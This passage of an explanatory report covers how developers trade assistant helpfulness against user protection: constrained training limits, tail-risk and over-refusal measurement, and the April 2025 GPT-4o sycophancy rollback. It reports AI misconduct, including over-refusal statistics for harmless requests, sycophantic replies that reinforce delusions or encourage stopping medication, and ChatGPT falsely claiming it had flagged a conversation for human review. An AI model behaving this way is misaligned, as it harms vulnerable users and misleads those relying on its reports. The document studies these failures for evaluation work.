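A stronger remedy limits how far the assistant may change the user's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers wrongly treat preferences as fixed targets. They review evidence that people hold several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values, and that using a technology changes these preferences. They want developers to govern that change so that people's values stay coherent, well informed and free from manipulation, and people endorse the result on reflection.

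A developer could try to write this as another limit, but it would have to depend on how the assistant changes a user's mind and whether she would accept that on reflection. A limit on the average difference between what users want after talking to the assistant and what they would otherwise have wanted would count against reply B, which gives the user reasons to reconsider, and might allow D, which leaves her decision unchanged. Kanwal and Tran recognise that some influence is legitimate, as in education and public health.

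That is hard to score because people's answers depend partly on how researchers ask about their preferences, and estimating what someone would otherwise have wanted requires a comparison group. The proposal is a conceptual framework, so the developer still has to find a workable measure.

Banning specific tactics is cruder but easier to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer who can't measure the important work can restrict competing activities instead of paying for the work itself. By the same logic, a developer could forbid the assistant to praise users' judgement on medical decisions or to make them feel guilty for leaving. These bans would also block harmless praise that some users would have welcomed, and the assistant may still learn in training to use a tactic that isn't banned.

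### The cost to people who were never at risk

Every remedy here makes the assistant less helpful to users who would have been fine without it. This is a serious objection, and simple averages can support it. Suppose a margin lowers everyone's task reward by 0.05 and prevents a harm of 0.8 to each of the 2% of users at risk. At λ = 1.18, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.8 × 1.18, or about 0.019 per user, well below the 0.05 loss. A developer would need a λ above 3.1 to justify the margin.

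The result changes if the margin applies only where the scores are doubtful. A spreadsheet formula carries little unmeasured harm, so a margin based on uncertainty barely affects it. Suppose the margin applies to 5% of users, including four-fifths of the people at risk. The loss is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 per user, and the benefit is about 0.015, six times as much. However, the assistant may need sensitive information to tell who is at risk, and Williams and colleagues showed that a model can use the same cues to exploit people.

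As with a stricter limit for vulnerable users, the loss is smaller when the assistant has a good reply to fall back on, so improving B reduces the loss from caution for everyone. Some of the apparent loss may not be real, because D's task reward includes the pleasure of being flattered.

These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above measured how much a margin reduces the help given to people who were not at risk. A developer can measure this by running the assistant on ordinary requests with and without the margin and comparing the quality of the answers.

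## Testing whether the limit holds, and for whom

In the solved medicine example, λ is 1.18 and the average protection cost exactly meets the limit of 0.2. Yet the assistant still gives 5% of these users reply A, which encourages them to stop their medicine and has a protection cost of 1.0. A developer who objects to this needs a stricter requirement than a limit on the average, and enough test data to check whether the trained assistant meets it.

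### Three stricter demands

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models in place of the ordinary average. In the solved example, the worst tenth is made up of the 5% of replies with a cost of 1.0 and another 5% with a cost of 0.2, so

CVaR = (0.05 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.2)/0.10 = 0.6

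which is three times the limit. If the developer limits this CVaR to 0.2 instead of limiting the average, the best policy never gives A. It discusses the risks (B) 92% of the time and declines (C) 8% of the time. The average task reward actually rises, from 0.52 to 0.56, but the policy has to move further from the reference model, and its KL divergence doubles from 0.41 to 0.83.

In version 2, where B is only a vague discussion, the stricter limit does reduce helpfulness somewhat. Without a KL penalty, the best policy under an average limit of 0.4 is a lottery between encouragement and refusal, with a task reward of 0.46. Under a CVaR limit of 0.4, the best policy is to give everyone B, the reply that no weighted sum could select, with a task reward of 0.40.

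Stochastic dominance requires that, for every level of cost, the share of a policy's replies above that level is no higher than the reference model's. The solved policy fails this test against a reference model that gives each of the three replies a third of the time. Only 5% of its replies have a cost above 0.2, compared with 33% for the reference model. But it declines less often, so 80% of its replies have a cost above 0, compared with 67%. To pass, it would have to decline at least a third of the time. The highest task reward within the average limit would then be 0.47, even without a KL penalty, instead of 0.60. Requiring dominance can therefore reduce task reward substantially when the reference model often declines.

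The developer can only estimate the average cost from a sample of replies, so a high-confidence limit allows for sampling error by applying to an upper bound on the average. With 4,000 test replies and the spread of costs in the solved policy, the 95% upper bound is about 0.005 above the measured average. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing should aim for an average of 0.19, which lowers the total that training maximises by only about 0.012.

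### HC-RLHF and the option of returning no model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a high-confidence limit into the training procedure. Their method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF and has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train a candidate model with a primal–dual loop, but require the average cost plus a margin to stay within the limit. The margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the costs, and makes the candidate more likely to pass the test.
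3. Have the candidate answer the safety-test prompts, score its replies with the cost model, and calculate an upper bound on the average.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

For m test replies with standard deviation s, the upper bound is

average cost + t·s/√m

where t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ, the chance of error that the developer accepts. The researchers prove that the procedure returns a model that breaks the limit with a probability of at most δ. This concerns repeated runs of the whole procedure, so δ = 0.1 doesn't mean that 10% of replies may be harmful. If a developer kept training bad candidates and testing each on fresh data, and each had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is 65%.

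The researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with 1,000 training prompts and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none broke the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would produce no failures only 4% of the time. But these trials reused data by resampling it, so they were not fully independent. Because no candidate failed, the experiment also didn't test whether the procedure rejects candidates that break the limit.

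In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with 72,000 training samples, 4,000 test samples and five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. However, they trained only one model per method at each limit. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%, so there was no sign that the margin made the model less helpful.

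The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and that the sample average follows a normal distribution. The normality assumption is weakest for rare, severe harm. If one reply in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test set of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing none. The researchers show that Hoeffding's inequality, which only requires the scores to have a known range, can replace the t-test. For scores from 0 to 1 and 4,000 replies, it adds 0.019 to the measured average at 95% confidence, almost four times the margin from the t-test in the medicine example.

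### Training on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses stochastic dominance in training. Its method, RAD, ranks the harm scores of replies from the new model and from a reference model, then compares the two models at every percentile. It adds up the amounts by which the new model's scores are lower and requires the total to reach a target.

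This is weaker than dominance, because the total leaves out percentiles where the new model is worse. In version 1, the solved policy's cost is 0.8 lower than the reference model's from the 67th to the 95th percentile, which adds 0.227 to the total. From the 20th to the 33rd percentile, its cost is 0.2 higher, a shortfall of 0.027. The policy therefore meets a target of 0.2 even though it does not dominate the reference model. The paper's guarantee accounts for this by subtracting the shortfall, which the researchers report usually approaches zero late in training.

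A developer can also give some percentiles more weight than others. Equal weights target the average, while weighting only the highest percentiles targets CVaR. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails data with seven different weightings, three times each. The cost model classified 55% of replies as safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with the CVaR weighting. The gain depends on the weighting, since equal weights gave 92% and a weighting focused on a single percentile gave 88%, with large differences between runs.

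The CVaR version also had a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's replies higher. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Two weightings that rise gradually towards the worst cases did better, at 28% against 20% and 30% against 21%.

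Developers can also limit the harm from the worst replies after training. In experiments reported in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), a calibrated procedure for sampling replies kept the CVaR of human-rated harm (the average over the worst replies) at its target. The procedure needed less sampling when machine ratings agreed more closely with human ones.

### When the worst cases can be controlled

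A tail limit is only useful if some policy can meet it and still do the task. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, investigated this with simulated robots instead of language models. In the navigation tasks, a robot had to reach goals among hazards, and in the locomotion tasks, it had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The robot received penalty points for each violation, and the limit was 25 points per episode.

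In their example, a robot has no violations in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, but the average over its worst tenth of runs (the CVaR) is 100.

The researchers first tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. Costs in the worst tenth of runs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most policies' mean costs also exceeded it. Only one set of results had a mean cost within the limit, at 19, but its cost in the worst tenth of runs was 139 and its robots barely did the task.

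They then examined 38 training runs that used four kinds of stricter constraint. As the constraints tightened, task performance fell towards zero while the tail stayed far above the budget. Losing task performance did not make the robot safe, because a robot that has stopped making progress can still spend a long time in a hazard.

The tail limit was easier to meet in locomotion tasks than in navigation tasks. A method that penalised the predicted tail cost met the limit in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks and in four of five runs on the last, but it failed on all four navigation tasks. Simpler methods, including a stricter limit on the average, also controlled the tail in locomotion, so the choice of algorithm doesn't explain the difference.

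Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when a policy can often produce runs that are both safe and successful. On one locomotion task, every run was safe and performance was good, while on one navigation task only 7% of runs were safe. The evidence is an association across eight tasks, and every success came from locomotion, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results.

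Similarly, in the medicine example, the tail limit reduces helpfulness only a little if the assistant can write a good version of reply B. Assistants can also refuse to answer, which is usually safer than a robot stopping in a hazard. This makes a tail limit easier for assistants to meet than for robots, but assistants may meet it by refusing.

### How many conversations a clean record needs

Suppose a developer tests n independent conversations and finds no harmful reply. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

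p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the developer needs about 30,000 clean conversations. If one of them is harmful, the requirement rises to about 47,000. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a million conversations would contain about 100 harmful ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses an exact version of this calculation and points out that a sample with no harmful replies gives a lower bound of zero, so the sample can't distinguish a rare harm from an impossible one.

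The conversations also have to be independent and relevant. If the developer collects 100 replies to each of 300 prompts, the 30,000 replies cover only 300 situations. Even if none of those prompts causes trouble, up to 1% of the prompts that users send still might. If the harm arises only in a subject that makes up 0.15% of conversations, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 45 on that subject. Even if none of those 45 shows the harm, the failure rate within the subject could still be as high as about 7%. The developer would learn much more from 30,000 conversations about that subject.

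Evaluations usually collect only one or a few replies per prompt, so they can also miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful replies to some prompts appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) search more efficiently by pausing generation at intervals and devoting more of the remaining computation to partial replies that seem more likely to end in the failure. This improved the estimates in their experiments, but someone still has to choose the prompts and define the failure.

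### Graders that make mistakes

Nobody can read 30,000 conversations carefully for every new model, so an automated grader usually does it. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes. Suppose its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 99% and the true rate of harm is 0.15%. Then the share it flags is

0.80 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985 = 0.0112

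or 1.12%. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 120 of the 150 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only 11% of its flags are right, and the flagged rate is more than seven times the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction from medical screening. For harm rates, it is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

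which gives 0.15% here. The developer estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have also labelled, and the researchers provide a confidence interval that allows for errors in those estimates.

For rare harms, the correction needs a very accurate estimate of specificity. If the developer assumes 99% when it is actually 98.9%, the corrected rate is 0.28%, almost double the true rate. By the researchers' variance formula, estimating the rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 240,000 human-labelled harmless replies. Having people review the flags takes less work. They would confirm about 120 of the 1,120 flags, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives the 150 harmful conversations.

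This still depends on knowing the judge's sensitivity, which can be low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of assistants that carry out transactions over several turns, the automated judge detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure. In one dataset, it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a rate from zero flags. At 20% sensitivity, 30,000 conversations with no confirmed harm show only that the harm rate is below about 0.05%, five times the bound from a perfect judge.

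*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader's sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, which means the grader is barely better than guessing.

### Averages over users

Suppose 1% of users get a harmful reply 20% of the time and everyone else gets one 0.1% of the time. The average rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

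The small group receives two-thirds of the harmful replies, but this assistant would still meet a limit of 0.5%. If the developer halved the rate of harmful replies for everyone else, the average would fall to 0.25%, but the rate for the people most at risk would stay the same. Training can produce this pattern, as Williams and colleagues showed in an experiment where 2% of users were gameable.

A limit on the worst replies doesn't distinguish harm concentrated on a few people from harm spread evenly. If 0.3% of replies are harmful, and each has a harm score of 1 while all others score 0, the worst 1% of replies has an average score (CVaR) of 0.3 in both cases. To detect the difference, the developer has to average the scores for each user or group first, then look at the highest averages.

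That requires enough data from each group. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about ten from the vulnerable group, with perhaps two failures. The 95% confidence interval for that group's failure rate would then be 3% to 56%. With 300 conversations from the group and the same failure rate, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 25%. The developer also has to know which groups to sample. For user protection, the relevant groups may be people in a particular state of mind, which is harder to identify than age or language.

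### Measuring over-refusal

An assistant could pass every test described so far by refusing everything. Developers therefore also need to test it on harmless requests. XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used test sets, contain harmless prompts worded like dangerous requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the assistant refuses.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured this alongside the rate of unsafe replies to toxic prompts for 21 open models. These are some of their OR-Bench results, rounded to one decimal place:

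| Model | Unsafe replies to toxic prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

The two rates were almost uncorrelated across all 21 models (−0.03). Models differ in both how cautious they are and how well they recognise danger, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of safety. Over-refusal was also uneven. On another test set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. The models tested were mostly small and older, and the two AI judges agreed much more closely on refusals than on unsafe replies.

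Newer models can still refuse many harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models paired harmful and harmless instructions. The average over-refusal rate was 11.9%, and 44 models were below 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at harmless biology research prompts, though there were only 12 of these prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost no prompts, whether or not they were harmless. Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate across the whole test ranged from 0% to 86.7% depending on how the researchers framed the prompts.

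A simple count of refusals misses partial ones. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) counts full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal separately. It compares standard safety fine-tuning with training models to adopt a role that is both helpful and safe. Llama-3.1-8B fully complied with 30% of harmless XSTest prompts after standard fine-tuning and 54% after role training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, full refusals fell from 40.0% to 27.2%, but partial refusals rose from 3.2% to 6.4%.

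Most of these prompts test caution about harm to other people. To test over-refusal in user protection, a developer could pair each risky request with a harmless one that resembles it. For the medicine example, the harmless request might come from a user whose doctor has told her to stop taking the medicine and who wants help remembering the schedule.

### Better judgement or more caution

If an update lowers both unsafe replies and over-refusals, the assistant has improved. If one rate falls and the other rises, the assistant may only have become more or less cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the assistant refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

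d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the assistant distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. Here are three invented assistants:

| Assistant | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| More cautious | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
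| Better at telling requests apart | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

On a graph with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, each value of d′ corresponds to a curve. The first two assistants are on the same curve, and the third is on a higher one, closer to the ideal top left corner. A developer who reported only H would rate the second and third assistants equally.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to an assistant, affect 13 models. Average c was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it fell in every model. Making the instructions more specific lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed d′, which went from 2.36 to 2.41. Stricter instructions therefore mostly made the models refuse more of everything. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model to classify the replies, and a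 human rater agreed with its final labels on only 69% of a small sample.

To measure user protection, a developer could count every cautious reply, whether it warns or declines, as a hit when the user is at risk and a false alarm when she isn't. Counting only refusals would be wrong here because it misses warnings. In the medicine example, A and B would both count as non-refusals, although one encourages the user and the other discusses the risks.

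The formulas for d′ and c assume that the signals follow normal curves with equal spread. A developer can avoid that assumption by training models with the old method at several values of λ and plotting F and H for each. A new method improves on the old one if its point lies above the resulting curve by more than the sampling error. That error can be large. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each. If 15 of those requests were harmless and a model refused none of them, its true over-refusal rate could still be as high as 18%.

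## Deciding on release and adjusting in use

A model can pass every test while people who have talked to it at length feel that something is wrong. The developer then has to decide whether to trust the scores or those people's judgment. In April 2025, OpenAI trusted the scores and released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, but withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

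The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it often tests such changes separately, then merges them into one candidate model and evaluates it.

The offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new model and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. Some of the OpenAI experts who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it.

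OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

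All of this concerns OpenAI's own tests and decisions, which it could know firsthand. It is less sure what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published no weights and no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal mattered.

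The proposed mechanism is plausible, as version 1 of the medicine example shows. At λ = 1.18, reply B, the good discussion of the risks, scores 0.36, and reply A, which encourages the user to stop her medicine, scores −0.18, so B leads by 0.54. Suppose an update adds two signals, each of which gives A 0.35 more than B. Either signal alone would cut B's lead to 0.19, but both together would put A ahead by 0.16. The developer has not changed λ, but it would now have to be about 1.38 for B to tie with A.

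The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured approval and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model on approval. A sycophantic model would likely do well on such a test, so the good result gave little reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

### Launch vetoes

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and, for some launches, an early trial with volunteers. These changes concern the decision to release, and OpenAI did not say it would stop using thumbs-up data as a reward.

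A veto on such evidence can easily become arbitrary. Suppose ten testers try each candidate, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to a good model and a 40% chance of objecting to a harmful one. If they judge independently, the number of objections needed for a veto makes a large difference:

| Objections needed | Good models blocked | Harmful models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% |

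With a threshold of one, most good updates would fail, and managers would soon start overruling the testers. Real testers are not independent, though, and all ten may miss flattery if nobody has told them to look for it.

When testers say an update "feels off", their objection justifies spending a few days finding out why, though it is a poor reason to cancel the update. In April 2025, OpenAI could have run the old and new models on disputes that already had an independent verdict and counted how often each sided with the user. If a harmful release would be 20 times as bad for the developer as a week's delay, the delay is worthwhile once the chance that the testers are right exceeds 5%.

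To keep managers from ignoring objections, the developer can set the threshold before testing starts and require anyone who overrules it to give written reasons. Someone other than the person responsible for the launch date should make the decision. A record of past objections and what happened afterwards would show which testers' doubts tend to be right.

Even a well-run veto depends on somebody noticing the problem. When OpenAI launched a version of GPT-5 on 15 August 2025, more than three months after its promise, it did not yet have the tests of emotional reliance and mental health that appear in its later safety report. OpenAI later ran them on that version, which scored 50.7% on emotional reliance and 27.3% on mental health, compared with 87.4% and 80.5% on the two self-harm tests. The tests may differ in difficulty, but the model scored much lower on the two subjects that OpenAI had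 not been measuring. The October update raised the emotional reliance score to 97.6% and the mental health score to 92.6%.

### Monitoring and adjustment after release

Once a model is in use, the developer can measure how often problems occur in real conversations. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.1 says that these measurements can capture changes in what users do, while the offline tests concentrate on conversations close to a worst case. These are typically very long and already contain undesired replies from earlier models, so a score of 90% on the tests doesn't mean that one ordinary reply in ten fails. A low rate of problems in real use can also hide poor behaviour in the conversations where it matters most.

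Monitoring protects users only if the developer acts on the results. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, the chatbot had convinced Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages, so the company had a way to detect the problem, though this does not show that anyone there saw such flags at the time.

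When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it, and it falsely told him that it had marked the conversation for human review. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and later sent a general message about chatbots making things up. Adler recommends that companies test whether their assistants describe their own abilities honestly and that they staff support teams to handle such reports. Reports from users who have come to harm are rare and valuable evidence, because automated scores seldom show what happened to someone after a conversation.

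Developers can also adjust an assistant without retraining it. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. It also uses safety summaries, which are short notes that carry signs of distress into later chats. These let the assistant become more cautious with one person rather than with everyone. This resembles the moving limit that Manir and Oates proposed, but OpenAI's version is in use.

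OpenAI also checked whether the summaries made replies worse for everyone else, and found no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies written with and without them. This is the right comparison, although preferences may not reflect losses that users can't see. Reviewers rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note about someone's mental state could make the assistant needlessly cautious in a later conversation.

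### Results from newer models

By late 2026, OpenAI was claiming that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October. OpenAI also says that its newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

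That would cut failures from 14% of responses to 1%, but long conversations contain many responses. If each response had an independent 1% chance of failing, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower that chance. The failure rate also doesn't measure how serious the remaining failures are.

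*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of five models by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London. A researcher playing "Lee", a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, held a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT, running GPT-5.0 Instant. The researchers then gave each model none, some or all of this conversation, followed by one of 16 test messages, such as a romantic declaration or a plan by Lee to cut off his family. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky and protective behaviour, without knowing which model had written it.

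| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast came out in November 2025, a year and a half after this version of GPT-4o, and did no better, so a later release date does not guarantee safety. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation, while GPT-5.2 and Claude became more protective as the conversation grew longer. A test of single messages would therefore have underestimated how dangerous GPT-4o was and how safe the other two were.

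In one test message, which resembled the medicine example, Lee proposed to stop his psychiatric medication without consulting anyone. Given the full conversation, GPT-4o advised him to speak to his prescriber, but it also accepted the idea that the medication was dulling his perception of the simulation and suggested that he keep a log of what came through without it. A judge who checked only for a referral to a doctor would have passed this reply.

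The raters agreed well with one another, but the researchers collected only one reply for most combinations of model, message and conversation length. They also tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so the results do not measure progress since the update that OpenAI withdrew.

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger test and published the results in August 2026. The test covered more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

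OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with their assistants, which made the simulated users more realistic. Transluce published its transcripts and a template of its agreements with the companies so others can check the work. It tested the older models only through the interface for software developers, so people who used them in an app may have had a different experience. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages don't estimate how often real users encounter these failures.

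The remaining problems often arise when the assistant treats a dangerous situation as an ordinary task. It may help the user write a farewell note, or a story about suicide that is plainly about the user. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that such help increasingly appears in the same response as advice to seek support. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, one rater wrote that GPT-5 had redirected the user and reinforced the delusion "in one sentence". If training combines the rewards in a weighted sum, credit for the advice could cancel out the penalty for the harm.

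*DelusionEval* (2026) reports less favourable results. It has models continue the real chat histories of 18 people who experienced delusions and psychological harm, and finds no reliable link between a model's release date and how often it shows delusion-linked behaviour. On the three measures about the user's relationship with the chatbot, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 had rates of 5.5%, 10.7% and 23.8%, while the newer and larger Claude Opus 4.7 had 6.9%, 31.1% and 40.8%. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

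Different conversations and different lists of behaviours probably explain much of the disagreement. Transluce's clearest improvements are for users in obvious crisis, whereas histories from real cases may contain weeks of shared beliefs and affection. Developers have good evidence that training can greatly reduce the worst replies, but weaker evidence that the improvement lasts through a long relationship.

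### Published priorities

Companies also publish rules for how an assistant should rank helpfulness and user protection. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but the GPT-4o update broke that rule and no test detected it. OpenAI concluded that it needs strong evaluations to check whether its models meet its stated goals.

For conversations about self-harm or violence, OpenAI describes combining a fixed rule with judgement. The assistant should refuse the unsafe part of a request, answer the rest cautiously where it safely can, and become more cautious as signs of danger build up. The guidance for Claude, discussed in the opening section, leaves more to case-by-case judgement, including how much weight to give a user's consent to a risk.

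An assistant that always puts protection first is easier to predict and check, but in the medicine example it refuses even when it could discuss the risks well. An assistant that weighs protection against helpfulness can avoid that refusal, provided it recognises who is at risk.

A strict rule against writing stories about suicide would turn away novelists and people writing about a bereavement. Case-by-case judgement could help them and still protect someone writing about her own plans, but only if the assistant can tell the difference. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that". Until they improve, a fixed rule for a few severe harms, with judgement for everything else, seems safer than leaving every case to judgement.

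### Damages and legal limits

A law can set a limit by forbidding a reply or requiring a safeguard, however much helpfulness is lost. Lawsuits work more like a weight, because they can make the developer pay for harm after it has happened. At least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o had been filed against OpenAI by October 2026, according to Digital Trends, and Axios reports that Florida has also sued the company.

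Court-awarded damages give developers a reason to protect users even where no rule covers the harm. But if courts award exactly the value of the harm and only one harmed user in twenty wins a case, a developer expects to pay only a twentieth of the harm its assistant causes. The expected payment is even lower for a harm such as emotional dependence, which builds up slowly and is hard to trace to particular messages.

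A legal limit avoids this discount only if someone can check whether the developer complies. Regulators can easily verify that an assistant displays a crisis line, but to enforce a ban on fostering unhealthy dependence, they would face the same measurement problems that developers already have. A limit on average harm could also leave a small group of users badly protected, as it can in training, so a rule would have to specify whom it covers and how to count failures.

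### Who should set the exchange rate

The case for letting users decide how much an assistant protects them is stronger for a frank discussion of a medicine's risks than for a setting that makes the assistant more agreeable. Adults take risks with their health, money and relationships, and a company that overrides their choices may withhold information they need. But people can't consent to an effect they don't notice. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers behind the *Science* study of sycophancy, makes this point in The Indian Express' *Top AI chatbots endorsed harmful user behaviour in 51% of cases*. Users know that chatbots flatter them, he says, but not that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

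Clinicians are another candidate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* presented a set of mental health conversations that the company had developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes the scoring. For each of 1,215 synthetic conversations, two specialists independently wrote criteria and a third reviewed them. Each good or bad behaviour received between −10 and 10 points according to its clinical importance. The criteria cover respect for the user's autonomy as well as safety.

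When points for different features of a reply are added together, their values determine how much helpfulness makes up for a safety failure. A reply that earns 6 points for practical guidance and loses 10 for missing an emergency scores −4, but a second useful feature worth 6 points would raise the total to 2. Whether anything should make up for missing an emergency is partly a moral question, which clinical training alone doesn't answer.

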